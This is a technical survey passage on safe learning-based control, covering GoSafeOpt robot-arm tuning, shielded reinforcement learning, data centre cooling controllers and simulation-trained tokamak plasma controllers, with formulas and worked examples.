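The arm's hand had to follow a path close to the wall. Its controller acts like a set of springs that pull the hand toward the path, and the team tuned three numbers, the stiffness in each direction. In each trial the arm runs the whole path with fixed settings a, always from the same starting position. The trial yields two measurements. The performance f(a) is higher the more closely the hand follows the path. The margin g(a) is the smallest clearance from the wall at any moment of the trial, and a negative margin is a failure. The problem is to

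maximise f(a) subject to g(a) ≥ 0

where both functions are unknown at the start.

GoSafeOpt estimates them with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a function's value at untested points and gives an error bar for each prediction. It relies on a kernel k(a, a′), which describes how strongly the results at two settings should resemble each other. Usually the resemblance is strong for similar settings and fades with distance. After n trials with measured margins y, the predicted margin μ and its variance σ² at a new setting a are

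μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ (K + vI)⁻¹ k(a)

Here K holds the kernel values between all pairs of tested settings, k(a) holds those between a and each tested setting, v is the variance of the measurement noise, and I is the identity matrix. The error bar is narrow near tested settings and wide elsewhere. For safety only its lower end matters:

l(a) = μ(a) − √β · σ(a)

The number β sets how pessimistic the estimate is. If a later trial would lower l(a), the method keeps the earlier, higher value.

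The method also needs a limit L on how much the margin can change per unit change in the settings. If a tested setting has a pessimistic margin of 3 centimetres, and the margin can change by at most 10 centimetres per unit, then every setting within 0.3 units must be safe too. The set of certified settings after n trials is therefore

Sₙ = {a : l(a′) − L · ‖a − a′‖ ≥ 0 for some a′ in Sₙ₋₁}

When there are several constraints, a setting must pass this test for each one. Sₙ contains controller settings, unlike the safe sets of a safety filter, which contain states of the plant.

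Suppose the arm has a single stiffness setting, and 0.6 is known to be safe. The kernel is 25 · exp(−(a − a′)² / 0.18), in square centimetres, the noise standard deviation is 0.4 centimetres, √β = 2 and L = 10. The margin measured in a first trial at 0.6 is 4 centimetres. The formulas then give μ = 3.97 and σ = 0.40, so the pessimistic margin is 3.18 centimetres. Dividing this by L gives 0.318, so settings within 0.318 of the tested value, from about 0.28 to 0.92, are certified safe.

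At 0.9, the Gaussian process predicts a margin of 2.4 centimetres, give or take 8. That prediction alone would not be enough to permit a trial, but the limit on the slope certifies 0.9. Suppose a trial there then measures 2 centimetres. The pessimistic margin is 1.21 centimetres, so the certified range now extends to 1.02. The first trial extended the range upward by 0.32 and the second by only 0.10. The steps shrink with the margin, so the search slows as it nears the limit.

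For each test, GoSafeOpt picks the certified setting with the widest error bar among those that could still be the best or could enlarge the certified set. This local stage ends when the error bars of all such settings are narrower than a chosen tolerance and the certified set has stopped growing.

### Crossing an unsafe gap

Suppose the margin in the example is negative between 1.15 and 1.35 but positive again above 1.35, where the arm follows its path best. The local stage can never reach the settings above 1.35, because it would have to certify settings inside the gap. SafeOpt, an older method that has only a local stage, stops at this point. GoSafeOpt then begins a global stage, where it tests settings outside the certified set and is ready to interrupt each trial.

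To interrupt a trial safely, the method needs a backup controller for whatever state the arm is in. It collects these controllers during the local stage, without extra trials. Each safe trial passes through many states, and for each one the method stores the setting and the state as a pair (aₛ, xₛ). What the arm does next depends only on its current state and settings, so if it returns to xₛ and the method switches to aₛ, the arm will repeat the rest of a safe trial.

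In practice the arm will rarely return to exactly the same state, so the method checks whether it is close enough. At every check, the trial may continue only if some stored pair satisfies

l(aₛ) ≥ Lₓ · (‖x − xₛ‖ + Δ)

where x is the current state, Lₓ limits how fast the margin can change with the state, and Δ is the furthest the state can move before the next measurement. With a pessimistic margin of 3.18 centimetres, Lₓ = 1 and Δ = 0.5 centimetres, the arm may stray up to 2.68 centimetres from a stored state. (This treats the state as a position only. The real one also includes velocities.)

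When no stored pair passes the check, the controller switches to the stored setting with the largest remaining margin. The switch comes in time because the check passed at the previous measurement and already allowed for the state to move by Δ, the most it can move between measurements.

If a trial finishes without the backup taking over, its setting must be safe, so GoSafeOpt adds the setting to the certified set and starts a new local stage around it. If the backup does take over, GoSafeOpt records the setting as failed, but may test it again once later trials have added more stored states.

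A predecessor called GoSafe could also cross gaps, but it had to explore the states themselves on a coarse grid. This becomes difficult with more than three state quantities, and the arm's task has six. GoSafeOpt stores only the states its trials visit.

### Results in simulation and on the real arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks and one real one.

| Task | Settings tuned | Trials per method | Unsafe trials with GoSafeOpt | Unsafe trials with other methods |
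|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position (simulated) | 2 | 20 runs of 200 | 0.1% | SafeOpt: none |
| Following a path (simulated) | 4 | 20 runs of 200 | none | SafeOptSwarm: none; EIC: more than 15 on average |
| Following a path beside a wall (real arm) | 3 | 3 runs of 50 | none | SafeOptSwarm: none |

In the first task, the good settings lay in a separate safe region. SafeOpt never reached it and barely improved on the starting settings. GoSafeOpt reached it and came within 0.007 of the best score from an exhaustive search of the simulator. Its unsafe trials, about four in 4,000, all happened in the local stage, so SafeOpt might well have had the same failures if it had started in that region. The team could have prevented the unsafe trials with a larger β, but learning would have been slower.

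The second task included a comparison with EIC (expected improvement with constraints), which avoids settings that look unsafe but may still test them. EIC performed about as well as GoSafeOpt in the end, but it ran more than 15 unsafe trials on average, each of which could have been a collision on a real arm.

On the real arm, the settings could range from 0 to 1.2 times the manufacturer's reference stiffness, and the known safe starting point was 0.6 in every direction. The experiment compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt for larger numbers of settings. Neither method had a failure. The arm followed the path considerably better with GoSafeOpt's settings than with SafeOptSwarm's, and also better than with the manufacturer's own. In two of the three directions, GoSafeOpt chose a stiffness of 1.2, the highest value allowed, so the best value may be higher.

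At least once, a setting under test sent the arm toward the wall and the backup steered it away. None of the 150 trials failed, which is encouraging, but if the trials were independent, the failure rate could still be as high as 2% at 95% confidence.

### Why the guarantee does not extend to large networks

Sukhija and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every trial in the search is safe, where the designer chooses δ. The proof assumes that there is at least one safe setting to start from and that the margin varies smoothly, with known limits on how fast it can change. The measurement noise must be independent from trial to trial, and large errors must be about as rare as under a normal distribution. The state must not move further than a known distance between measurements. The constraint must concern the worst moment of a trial, such as the closest approach to a wall.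 The proof does not cover limits on a total that builds up during the trial, because two stretches that are each within the limit can exceed it together.

The smoothness condition is the hardest to be sure of. In the one-dimensional example, suppose the margin can fall by 20 centimetres per unit instead of 10. The method would still certify 0.9 after the first trial, but the true margin there could be 4 − 0.3 × 20 = −2 centimetres, so the arm could break the constraint on its second trial. Sukhija and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are hard to verify in practice. Their method learns from real trials, but its guarantee depends on the kernel, β and the distance measure, and they used a simulator to find suitable ranges for these. They then refined the remaining values in cautious experiments on the arm.

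Three stiffness settings are also far easier to tune than a neural network. If a designer divides each range into 12 steps, there are 1,728 combinations of three settings and 20,736 of four. A modest network that computes 6 inputs from 17 measurements, with two layers of 256 neurons, has about 72,000 adjustable weights. Certifying neighbours hardly helps with so many weights, because changing each one by just 0.001 moves the whole set a distance of 0.27, which is most of the 0.32 that the first trial in the example certified.

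A network with random weights also gives the engineer no safe setting to start from, whereas a spring-like controller at moderate stiffness already behaves roughly as it should. The arm's controller had most of its behaviour built in, and the trials only adjusted it.

### Training whole networks with fewer failures

Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, present a method for training full networks, called Dyna-SAuR. All of their experiments are simulated. The method learns three things in turn and then repeats the cycle:

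1. Seven networks learn from recorded data to predict the plant's next state. Disagreement between them marks a prediction as uncertain, as in the filter by Frauenknecht and colleagues.
2. A safety filter learns by trial and error inside this learned model. It earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and certain. A step that is either unsafe or uncertain costs 100 points and ends the run.
3. The policy learns with the filter in place, partly in the model and partly on the plant. Each cycle adds 40,000 new steps of plant data, and the networks then learn again from the larger record.

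The filter receives the same penalty for entering an uncertain region as for a crash, so it keeps the plant where the model is reliable. Each cycle's data widens that reliable region.

The filter outputs a rule that separates permitted inputs from forbidden ones. For a cart that accepts a force between −1 and 1, this rule is a single number u, also between −1 and 1. The sign of u gives the direction in which to push the cart, and its size sets how strict the rule is. A positive u permits only forces of at least 2u − 1. With u = 0.8, the cart must receive a force of at least 0.6, while u = 0.1 permits any force of at least −0.8. Training includes a small penalty on the size of u to keep the filter from being stricter than necessary.

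In one test task, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a goal near the end of its track. In the other, a two-legged walker had to move forward while keeping its body's height and tilt within limits. If the walker jumps too hard, no input in mid-air can keep it below its height limit.

Eisele and colleagues compared Dyna-SAuR with three other learners:

- PPO-Lagrangian, which limits only the average number of failures
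- DH-RL, which learns a filter by interacting with the task's simulator directly
- Infoprop-Dyna, which learns a model but has no protection against failure

All three had at least 100 times as many failures during training as Dyna-SAuR, which failed at most once in each of its ten training runs with the cart. Dyna-SAuR also received more reward than the two safety methods on the cart task and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on the walker task. Infoprop-Dyna, which has no safety constraint, received the most reward on both tasks.

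The failure counts leave out the data that Dyna-SAuR needs before it starts. The team collected 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker, without any safety constraint. They used a stabilising controller with added noise and replaced every second input with a random one. At 50 inputs a second, 4 million steps would take a real robot 22 hours. Records from an existing controller could replace these data, but they would need a wide variety of inputs, which operators of a delicate machine normally avoid.

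In a test on the cart, the learned model's one-step error stayed below 0.01 at every point it classed as certain, which is where it needed to be accurate. But the walker's performance stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues name slow expansion of the certain region in high-dimensional tasks as a limitation.

### Putting a number on the risk

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) calculate a lower bound on the probability that a run stays safe. They also use a Gaussian process, but theirs predicts the plant's next state instead of the margin of a whole trial. All their experiments are also simulated.

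Like model predictive shielding, the method checks whether a backup controller could still take over safely after each proposed input. It computes a region of likely states for each of the next N steps instead of simulating a single run. It allows the input only if all these regions satisfy the constraints and the last one lies inside the backup controller's safe set.

Each check leaves a small probability εₜ that the prediction was wrong. Over a run of T steps these probabilities add up to at most their sum:

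P(no violation during the run) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T)

For a simulated hopping robot, εₜ was 0.0001 and a run lasted 1,000 steps, which gave a bound of 0.90. On nine other tasks, εₜ was 0.00001 and the bounds ranged from 0.90 to 0.99.

These numbers apply to a single run. With a bound of 0.98, 1,000 training runs could include an average of 20 failures without contradicting the theorem, whereas the δ in GoSafeOpt's guarantee covers the entire search. The bound also requires a well-calibrated model, which the method lacked early in training, so some violations occurred. The designer has to provide the backup controller and its safe set, because the method does not learn them. For the hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli derived the controller from the simulator's own dynamics.

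By the end of training, the shielded policies had no violations in any of the five training runs on each of the ten tasks. PPO-Lagrangian broke a constraint in every run on four of the tasks. Constrained policy optimization was safe in 90% to 100% of runs, depending on the task. Two earlier shielding methods also had no violations, but they used exact knowledge of the plant and ran without noise or disturbances.

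The shield sometimes greatly reduced performance. When the task was to move the cart at a set speed while balancing the pole, the shielded policy earned 31 points, while constrained policy optimization earned 152 and kept 98% of its runs safe. On the hopping robot, the shield replaced the policy's input with the backup controller's at every step, so the backup controller alone earned the full 1,000 points for keeping the robot upright. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that the method depends critically on a good backup controller and a large enough safe set, and that finding such a set for a complex robot remains an open problem.

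## Learning on a live data centre cooling plant

Unlike most complex robots, a data centre's cooling plant already has good backup controllers, the conventional ones that run it. Servers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and these controllers remove it by adjusting fans, pumps and chillers, the machines that cool the water. They are reliable but often use more energy than necessary. A learning controller can search for savings, and the conventional controllers can take over if it makes a mistake. Operators know which temperatures are acceptable, and they usually have time to notice a mistake because temperatures take minutes to change. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) gives an allowed range of 18 to 30 °C for most of the company's existing data centres. Because of conditions like these, Google's engineers could let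 controllers learn on live equipment.

### Three hours of limited exploration

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes a controller that learned to cool a server floor in a large data centre after three hours of exploration. The floor had dozens of air handling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water and into the aisles, where the servers draw it in. Each unit takes two inputs, a fan speed and a valve opening that sets the flow of water. The controller had to hold the aisle temperatures and air pressures at chosen targets while using as little power and water as possible.

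During exploration, each input followed its own random walk:

uₜ₊₁ = max(u_min, min(u_max, uₜ + vₜ))

Here vₜ is a random change between −Δ and Δ, drawn again every 30 seconds. The team based the range from u_min to u_max on records of past operation, and limited Δ because large jumps can wear out the equipment. For example, a fan might be allowed to run between 40% and 80% of full speed and change by at most 2 percentage points per step. From 60%, it could only move to between 58% and 62%, and it would need at least 20 steps, or ten minutes, to cross the whole range.

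These limits apply to the inputs, so they do not guarantee safe temperatures. Every fan could drift to the bottom of its range at once, a combination the records may not contain. This is very unlikely with dozens of fans moving independently, and it could not happen suddenly.

Three hours of data contained only 360 time steps, but this was enough because the model is simple. It predicts each measurement as a weighted sum of recent measurements and inputs at nearby units. Units with the same surrounding layout share weights, so each step provides many training examples. Like a predictive filter, the controller uses the model to plan ahead and replans at every step. It must keep inputs within their ranges but can deviate from the temperature targets.

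Lazic and colleagues also tested whether the data centre's existing records could have replaced the exploration. They fitted a second model to a week of records, 56 times as much data as the exploration had produced, and its control costs were 7% higher than those of the model trained on exploration. The existing controllers had kept the plant so steady that the records showed little of what happens when an input changes. A third model learned from three hours in which the controller always sent the input with the lowest predicted cost, without deliberate exploration. Its control costs were 27% higher. Each model controlled the floor's cooling for only about a day, but the model trained on random exploration had the lowest costs at every combination of server load and water temperature that the team compared.

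The new controller cut the cost of cooling the floor by 6% compared with the existing controllers when it used the same kind of temperature target, and by about 9% when it regulated the aisle temperature directly. The old controllers were still cheaper when the load was low and the water cool. Lazic and colleagues say they would need longer tests to measure the savings precisely. They report how closely temperatures followed their targets, but not whether or how often a temperature passed its limit.

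### Longer trials and automatic hand-back

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that ran the cooling of several Google data centres for months. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how different inputs would affect energy use. The system discarded inputs with uncertain predictions and checked the rest against the operators' limits, and the local control system checked the chosen input again. If the system broke a limit, the old rules took over gradually so that the settings did not jump. The engineers also confined the system to a narrower range than the plant could tolerate, which gave up some of the possible savings.

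Energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its historical level at launch and about 30% below it nine months later. The comparison is with earlier operation, so other changes at the sites may account for part of the difference. Gamble and Gao do not report the number of violations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was not ordinary predictive control.

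The survey does count the trials in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022), which adapted Google's method to two other buildings. One was a university and the other combined shops, flats and a clinic. Both had chiller plants, but their demand for cooling varied more than a data centre's because people came and went. Each trial lasted three months, and the learned and existing controllers ran the plant on alternate days so that both faced similar weather.

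Every five minutes, the learned controller generated up to 100,000 candidate inputs, each a combination of 12 settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps. It chose among them as follows:

1. It kept only candidates that met all 59 limits on the inputs themselves.
2. Ten neural networks predicted the highest or lowest value that each of 24 constrained measurements would reach in the next 15 minutes. The controller discarded a candidate if the average prediction, plus one standard deviation of the ten predictions, broke a limit.
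3. In 95% of cases it sent the remaining candidate with the lowest predicted energy use, after a penalty for uncertainty. In the other 5% it explored by drawing at random from the remaining candidates, with a preference for those that were promising but uncertain.

Suppose the chilled water must stay below 7.2 °C, and the networks predict a peak of 6.8 °C. The check adds one standard deviation to the prediction, so a candidate with a standard deviation of 0.3 °C passes at 7.1 °C, while one with 0.5 °C fails at 7.3 °C. This margin is modest. Even if the prediction errors were normally distributed with exactly the estimated standard deviation, the water would exceed the limit 16% of the time for a candidate that only just passed. About 14 inputs a day were exploratory, and these had passed the same checks as any other input.

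The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site. It saved more in cool weather and at low load. It broke some limits on measurements, about as often as the existing controller did. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet, so the engineers relaxed them. Small violations of these limits were tolerable. If a violation exceeded a set tolerance or the list of candidates was empty, the plant automatically returned to the existing controller, and a person had to switch the learned controller back on.

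The team had no accurate simulator, and, as at the data centre, old records were a poor substitute. The existing controller followed fixed rules, so many inputs hardly ever varied, and networks trained on its records ignored the inputs altogether. The team eventually trained only on data from the learned controller, although they had about ten times as much from the existing one.

The engineers used fixed rules, rather than the learned controller, to set one input, the number of running chillers. A chiller may switch on or off at most once every two hours, so turning one off safely requires knowing the demand two hours ahead. The predictions covered only 15 minutes.

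### A closed formula for correcting inputs

Searching 100,000 candidates is possible when the controller has a minute to decide. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, proposed a much faster method for physical systems such as data centre cooling and robots. Their safety layer is a safety filter that needs only a short formula to correct an input. For each constrained quantity cᵢ, such as a temperature, the layer predicts the value at the next time step:

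next cᵢ ≈ cᵢ + gᵢ(x) · u

Here gᵢ(x) lists how much cᵢ changes per unit of each part of the input u when the plant is in state x. A small neural network learns gᵢ from logged data. If the policy proposes u′ and the limit is Cᵢ, the correction is

λᵢ = max(0, (gᵢ · u′ + cᵢ − Cᵢ) / (gᵢ · gᵢ))

u = u′ − λⱼgⱼ, where j is the constraint with the largest λ

The numerator is the amount by which the predicted value exceeds the limit. If no predicted value exceeds its limit, every λ is zero and the input passes unchanged.

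Take an aisle at 26.0 °C with a real limit of 27 °C, where the engineers have set C to 26.5 °C to leave a margin. The inputs are changes in fan speed and valve opening, in units of 10 percentage points, and g = (−0.4, −0.3), so 10 points more fan speed cools the aisle by 0.4 °C. To save energy, the policy proposes u′ = (−2, −1), which is 20 points less fan speed and 10 points less valve opening. That would warm the aisle by 1.1 °C, to 27.1 °C. The formula gives

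λ = (1.1 + 26.0 − 26.5) / (0.16 + 0.09) = 2.4

u = (−2, −1) − 2.4 × (−0.4, −0.3) = (−1.04, −0.28)

The layer therefore lowers the fan speed by only 10.4 points and the valve opening by 2.8, and the predicted temperature is exactly 26.5 °C.

Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks that involved steering a ball or a spaceship between walls. With the layer, the policy broke no constraints in any of ten training runs per task. A penalty for going near the walls still left many violations. However, the layer's model came from 1,000 earlier runs per task with random inputs, each of which ended if it broke a constraint, and those violations are not included in the count of zero. When each earlier run instead repeated a single random input throughout, the model's predictions were more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. This fits the experience with steady records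 at the cooling plants.

The formula predicts only one step ahead, so it can miss a delayed effect. Suppose just a tenth of the warming in the example arrives in the first step. The network then learns g = (−0.04, −0.03) and predicts 26.11 °C, so the original proposal is allowed and the aisle starts warming toward 27.1 °C. If the policy makes no further changes, u′ is zero, so the formula predicts no further warming and does not intervene until the aisle has passed 26.5 °C. By then nearly 0.6 °C of warming is still to come, and only a tenth of any correction takes effect in the next step. Dalal and colleagues recommend a margin below the real limit and a backup controller for such cases, but a longer delay needs a larger margin.

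A different error occurs when the input has a nonlinear effect, because the prediction is always linear in the input, even though the values in g can change with the state. If cutting the fan speed by z units warms the aisle by 0.2z² degrees more than predicted, because less air reaches the far end, the corrected input in the example warms the aisle to 26.7 °C instead of 26.5 °C.

The formula also corrects for only one constraint at a time. If a second aisle is at 26.4 °C, with the same limit and g = (−0.1, −0.5), the original proposal would warm it to 27.1 °C, and its λ is 2.31. The first aisle's λ is larger, so the layer applies only that correction, which leaves the second aisle at 26.64 °C, above the limit. A solver that treated both constraints together would have met both with 12.9 points less fan speed and 0.6 points more valve opening. Dalal and colleagues argue that correcting for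 one constraint at a time is enough for avoiding obstacles, where usually only the nearest matters, but this is doubtful for a chiller plant with 24 limits on measurements.

### Simulators, digital twins and past records

Other teams chose not to explore on live equipment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) moved training to models built from plant data because trial and error could overheat servers and shut them down. Meta (2022) warned that a single miscalculation in a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power, and built a simulator to test control policies.

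Meta trains its policy in a physics-based simulator, starting from real recorded conditions. It can also use the simulator to produce conditions that have never occurred at the site and to train a policy for a new data centre that has no records. In a pilot that began in 2021, the policy set the airflow at one group of data centres. It reduced supply fan energy use by 20% and water use by 4%, and Meta says temperatures never left the permitted range. By 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

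Another reason to use simulation is that a controller needs a lot of training data. *Agile Reinforcement Learning through Separable Neural Architecture and Applications* (2026) points out that operators cannot practically do thousands of trial runs before they deploy a controller. In its experiments, a single run covers a simulated year.

*Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a digital twin, a simulator kept up to date with measurements from the plant. Policies train in the twin, which also simulates each input proposed during operation before the plant receives it. Staff can then approve, change or reject the input. The proposal is partly a response to distrust of AI. In surveys the paper cites, the share of respondents who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

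The best policy saved 4.09% of cooling energy and kept temperature and humidity within their limits, but the team measured this in the twin, not in the data centre. The twin's average error in predicting total cooling power was 1.86%, nearly half the size of the saving, so a live test could give a noticeably different result. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) likewise estimates savings with a learned model instead of a live trial. Its estimates for one year range from 13.4 to 82.1 megawatt-hours, depending on how cautious the assumptions are. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployment.

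In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) train their policy entirely on past records (offline reinforcement learning), rather than letting it explore on the live plant or in a simulator. They argue that a simulator of a server room is hard to calibrate and still differs greatly from the real room. Because the records have little variety, they build physical knowledge into the model, including which cooling units affect which sensors. They also penalise the policy during training for straying from the recorded inputs.

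They tested the policy in two rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. The operator at first let it control only four of the 11 cooling units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. Over 2,000 hours, it cut energy use by 14% to 21% compared with the existing controllers and broke no temperature limits. These savings cover only the air-cooling units, which used about 4% to 6% as much power as the servers. They leave out any extra energy for chilling the water, and the policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly wider.

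A policy is not necessarily safe just because it was learned from records. Zhan and colleagues compared their method with several others on a small test system with 22 servers. Two of the others, including a standard offline method, saved energy but let the temperature exceed its limit. Even a policy that never explored in training needs limits and a backup controller on a live system.

### When live exploration would be unacceptable

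The clearest reason not to explore would be a plant whose temperatures change faster. Suppose an aisle is 2 °C below its limit and warms by 0.1 °C a minute after a bad input. It takes 20 minutes to reach the limit, so a controller that acts every five minutes can correct itself several times, and the backup controller has time to take over. If the aisle warms by 1 °C a minute, it reaches the limit in two minutes, before the controller's next input.

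The backup controller must also be able to return the plant to a safe state. A conventional cooling controller can do this as long as it has spare cooling capacity. On a very hot day, when every chiller is already near full power, it may have none, so exploration that is safe in October could be unsafe on the same plant in July.

Small violations must also do little harm. At Luo and colleagues' sites, a new controller was acceptable if it broke limits about as often as the existing one. If one brief violation could destroy the equipment or injure someone, a margin of one standard deviation would be far too small. Lazic and colleagues suggest that a team without past records should start with a narrow range of inputs and widen it gradually, but this works only if the plant shows signs of trouble before it is damaged.

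Finally, the harm has to show up in the measurements soon after the input that caused it. Frequent switching wears out a chiller without immediately affecting the water temperature, so a fixed limit had to prevent it. If most serious risks were like this, fixed rules would have to cover so many inputs that the controller would have little left to learn.

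## Training fusion plasma controllers entirely in simulation

A controller has far less time to react to changes in a fusion plasma than in a server aisle. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to keep a plasma, a gas hot enough to conduct electricity, away from its walls. Coils around the ring produce part of the field, and an electric current through the plasma produces the rest. The controller sets the coil voltages to control the plasma's position, shape and current. A plasma that is taller than it is wide holds its heat better, but it is vertically unstable, so a small drift up or down keeps accelerating. In one experiment described below, the drift had a growth rate of 1,400 per second. At that rate, an uncorrected displacement of 1 millimetre becomes 10 centimetres in 3.3 milliseconds, which is too fast for an operator to step in.

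Learning also takes far more discharges than a real tokamak can supply. In *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) trained with 1,000 copies of a simulator that took about 2 seconds to compute each 0.1-millisecond step. Each copy therefore needed more than five hours to simulate a one-second discharge, but together they produced the equivalent of about 4,300 full discharges a day. A real tokamak running one discharge every half hour, day and night, would need 90 days to produce that many, and the harder tasks took weeks of training in simulation. In a talk on the same research, *Magnetic Control of Tokamak Plasmas through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tracey (2023) called training on hardware "impractical".

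### What losing the plasma can cost

A disruption is a sudden loss of the plasma's current and stored energy. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, will store up to about 1 gigajoule of magnetic energy, and a disruption would release it in a fraction of a second. Kruezi (2024), in *Disruption mitigation*, compares this to a 100-tonne locomotive hitting a wall at about 500 km/h. The heat can melt even tungsten, and repairs would halt operation for long periods. In 2018, ITER's scientific advisers called disruptions an existential threat to the project's mission.

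ITER will therefore have a system that shoots frozen hydrogen and neon into a failing plasma, so that the energy radiates across the whole wall. According to *ITER Disruption Mitigation System* (Jachmich, 2025), the system must be able to handle 350 megajoules of heat and 400 megajoules of magnetic energy before ITER runs on its full fusion fuel. The system must also limit the forces on the machine when the plasma current exceeds 8 to 9 million amperes.

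Much smaller disruptions have done damage. *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events in ITER* (Artola, Redl and colleagues, 2026) analyses two discharges at JET, a British tokamak, in which the plasma drifted upward into the wall. The one with 2.2 megajoules of heat melted beryllium tiles and threw off droplets, while the one with 0.21 megajoules melted nothing. ITER has since switched its wall design from beryllium to tungsten. Earlier calculations suggested that tungsten would begin to melt at about 10 million amperes, but in more detailed simulations, Artola and colleagues find that the new wall withstands these events. A single disruption may therefore do less damage than engineers feared. Planners still give each machine a disruption budget, which limits how much of this loading it can take over its lifetime. A controller that learned from thousands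 of failures would quickly use up that budget.

The first experiments took place on a much smaller machine, the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. Its plasmas carried up to about 150,000 amperes, a hundredth of ITER's 15 million. Magnetic energy rises with the square of the current, so a disruption in TCV releases less than a ten-thousandth as much energy as one in ITER would.

### One policy for 19 coils

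To build a conventional tokamak controller, engineers calculate the coil currents for a planned plasma shape in advance, then add separate feedback controllers for the plasma's position, current and shape. No sensor measures the shape directly, so another program reconstructs it from magnetic measurements during the discharge. A new shape can require a lot of redesign.

Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these parts with a single policy. It takes 92 magnetic and electrical measurements, along with the target shape and current, and sets the voltages of all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. Each calculation must finish within 50 microseconds, so the network is small, with about 266,000 weights. A larger network, the critic, estimates future rewards during training. It never runs on the machine,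 so it can be slower and have a memory of earlier steps.

The simulator computes the currents in the coils and the vessel, and the plasma shape in which magnetic forces balance the pressure. It does not compute how heat moves through the plasma. The team ran 5,000 copies of the simulator in parallel, and training usually took one to three days. They then installed the policy on TCV without retuning its weights. In each experiment, a conventional controller created the plasma and handed control to the policy at a preset time. In the first demonstration, this happened after less than a tenth of a second.

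TCV's archive of past discharges could not easily have replaced the simulator. Different combinations of voltages can produce the same plasma shape, and Degrave and colleagues doubt that the records cover enough of them. The archive also has few or no records of new shapes.

The reward measures how close the plasma is to its targets. Each error first becomes a quality score between 0 and 1. Tracey and colleagues use this form:

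quality = 2 / (1 + 19^((error − good) / (bad − good))), but never more than 1

An error at the "good" value scores 1 and an error at the "bad" value scores 0.1. The original settings for the shape were 0.5 and 5 centimetres, so an error of 1 centimetre scores 0.84 and one of 2 centimetres scores 0.55. The scores q₁, q₂, … are then combined with weights wᵢ:

reward = Σ wᵢ qᵢ e^(αqᵢ) / Σ wᵢ e^(αqᵢ)

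A negative α gives the lowest score the most weight. With α = −5 and equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a reward of 0.33, compared with a plain average of 0.6. Raising the lower score to 0.4 adds 0.11 to the reward, but raising the higher one to 1 changes it by less than 0.01. The policy therefore cannot make up for a very inaccurate shape with a very accurate current. Degrave and colleagues combined their scores in this way or with a geometric mean, and scaled the reward so that a second of perfect control earned 100 points.

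How strict the reward should be depends on the task. On a task that only required holding a simulated plasma's shape, Tracey and colleagues reduced the average shape error from 0.57 to 0.20 centimetres by setting "good" to zero and "bad" to 2.5 centimetres. They then tried equally strict settings on a harder task that involved moving X-points, the places where the plasma's boundary crosses itself. Training with these settings from the start raised the X-point error from 0.67 to 1.20 centimetres, because the policy rarely came close enough to earn much reward. Training with lenient settings first and strict ones afterwards reduced the error to 0.29 centimetres.

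### Penalties at the operating limits

If the policy breaks an operating limit in training, the simulated run stops, and the policy receives a large negative reward and no further reward after that. The algorithm therefore lowers its estimate of the reward to expect from the inputs that led up to the limit, and over many runs the policy learns to stay away from it. One limit is the maximum coil current. Another concerns the edge safety factor, the number of times a magnetic field line near the plasma's edge travels the long way round the ring for each turn the short way. When this factor falls below about 2, the plasma tends to develop large distortions.

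This does not prove that the policy will always stay within the limits. Discounting shrinks distant penalties especially fast here because each step lasts only 0.1 milliseconds. With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 100 milliseconds ahead keeps 0.004% of its value. If a coil current takes half a second to rise to its maximum, the penalty has almost no effect on the policy until the last few hundredths of a second. The policy may then learn to reduce the current only at the last moment, when a small disturbance could be enough to push it over the limit.

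Simulated tests can catch some of these failures, but the simulator cannot reproduce a disruption. It assumes the plasma is the same all the way round the ring and its forces are in balance, while the events that Artola and colleagues model involve large asymmetric distortions. Operating limits stand in for disruptions during training, so disruptions with causes not covered by those limits never occur and are never penalized. Degrave and colleagues state that their controllers are "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a machine that cannot tolerate certain disruptions, they call for a simpler fallback controller or an interlock.

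### Preparing the policy for simulator errors

Even a short delay matters when an instability grows at 1,400 per second, because the displacement doubles in half a millisecond. If the measurements and power supplies together took that long to respond, a correction sized for a 1-millimetre displacement would take effect when the displacement had grown to 2 millimetres. Degrave and colleagues therefore estimated the delays and the measurement noise from TCV data and built them into the simulator. They also included a constant error in the power supplies' voltage and another that changed from run to run.

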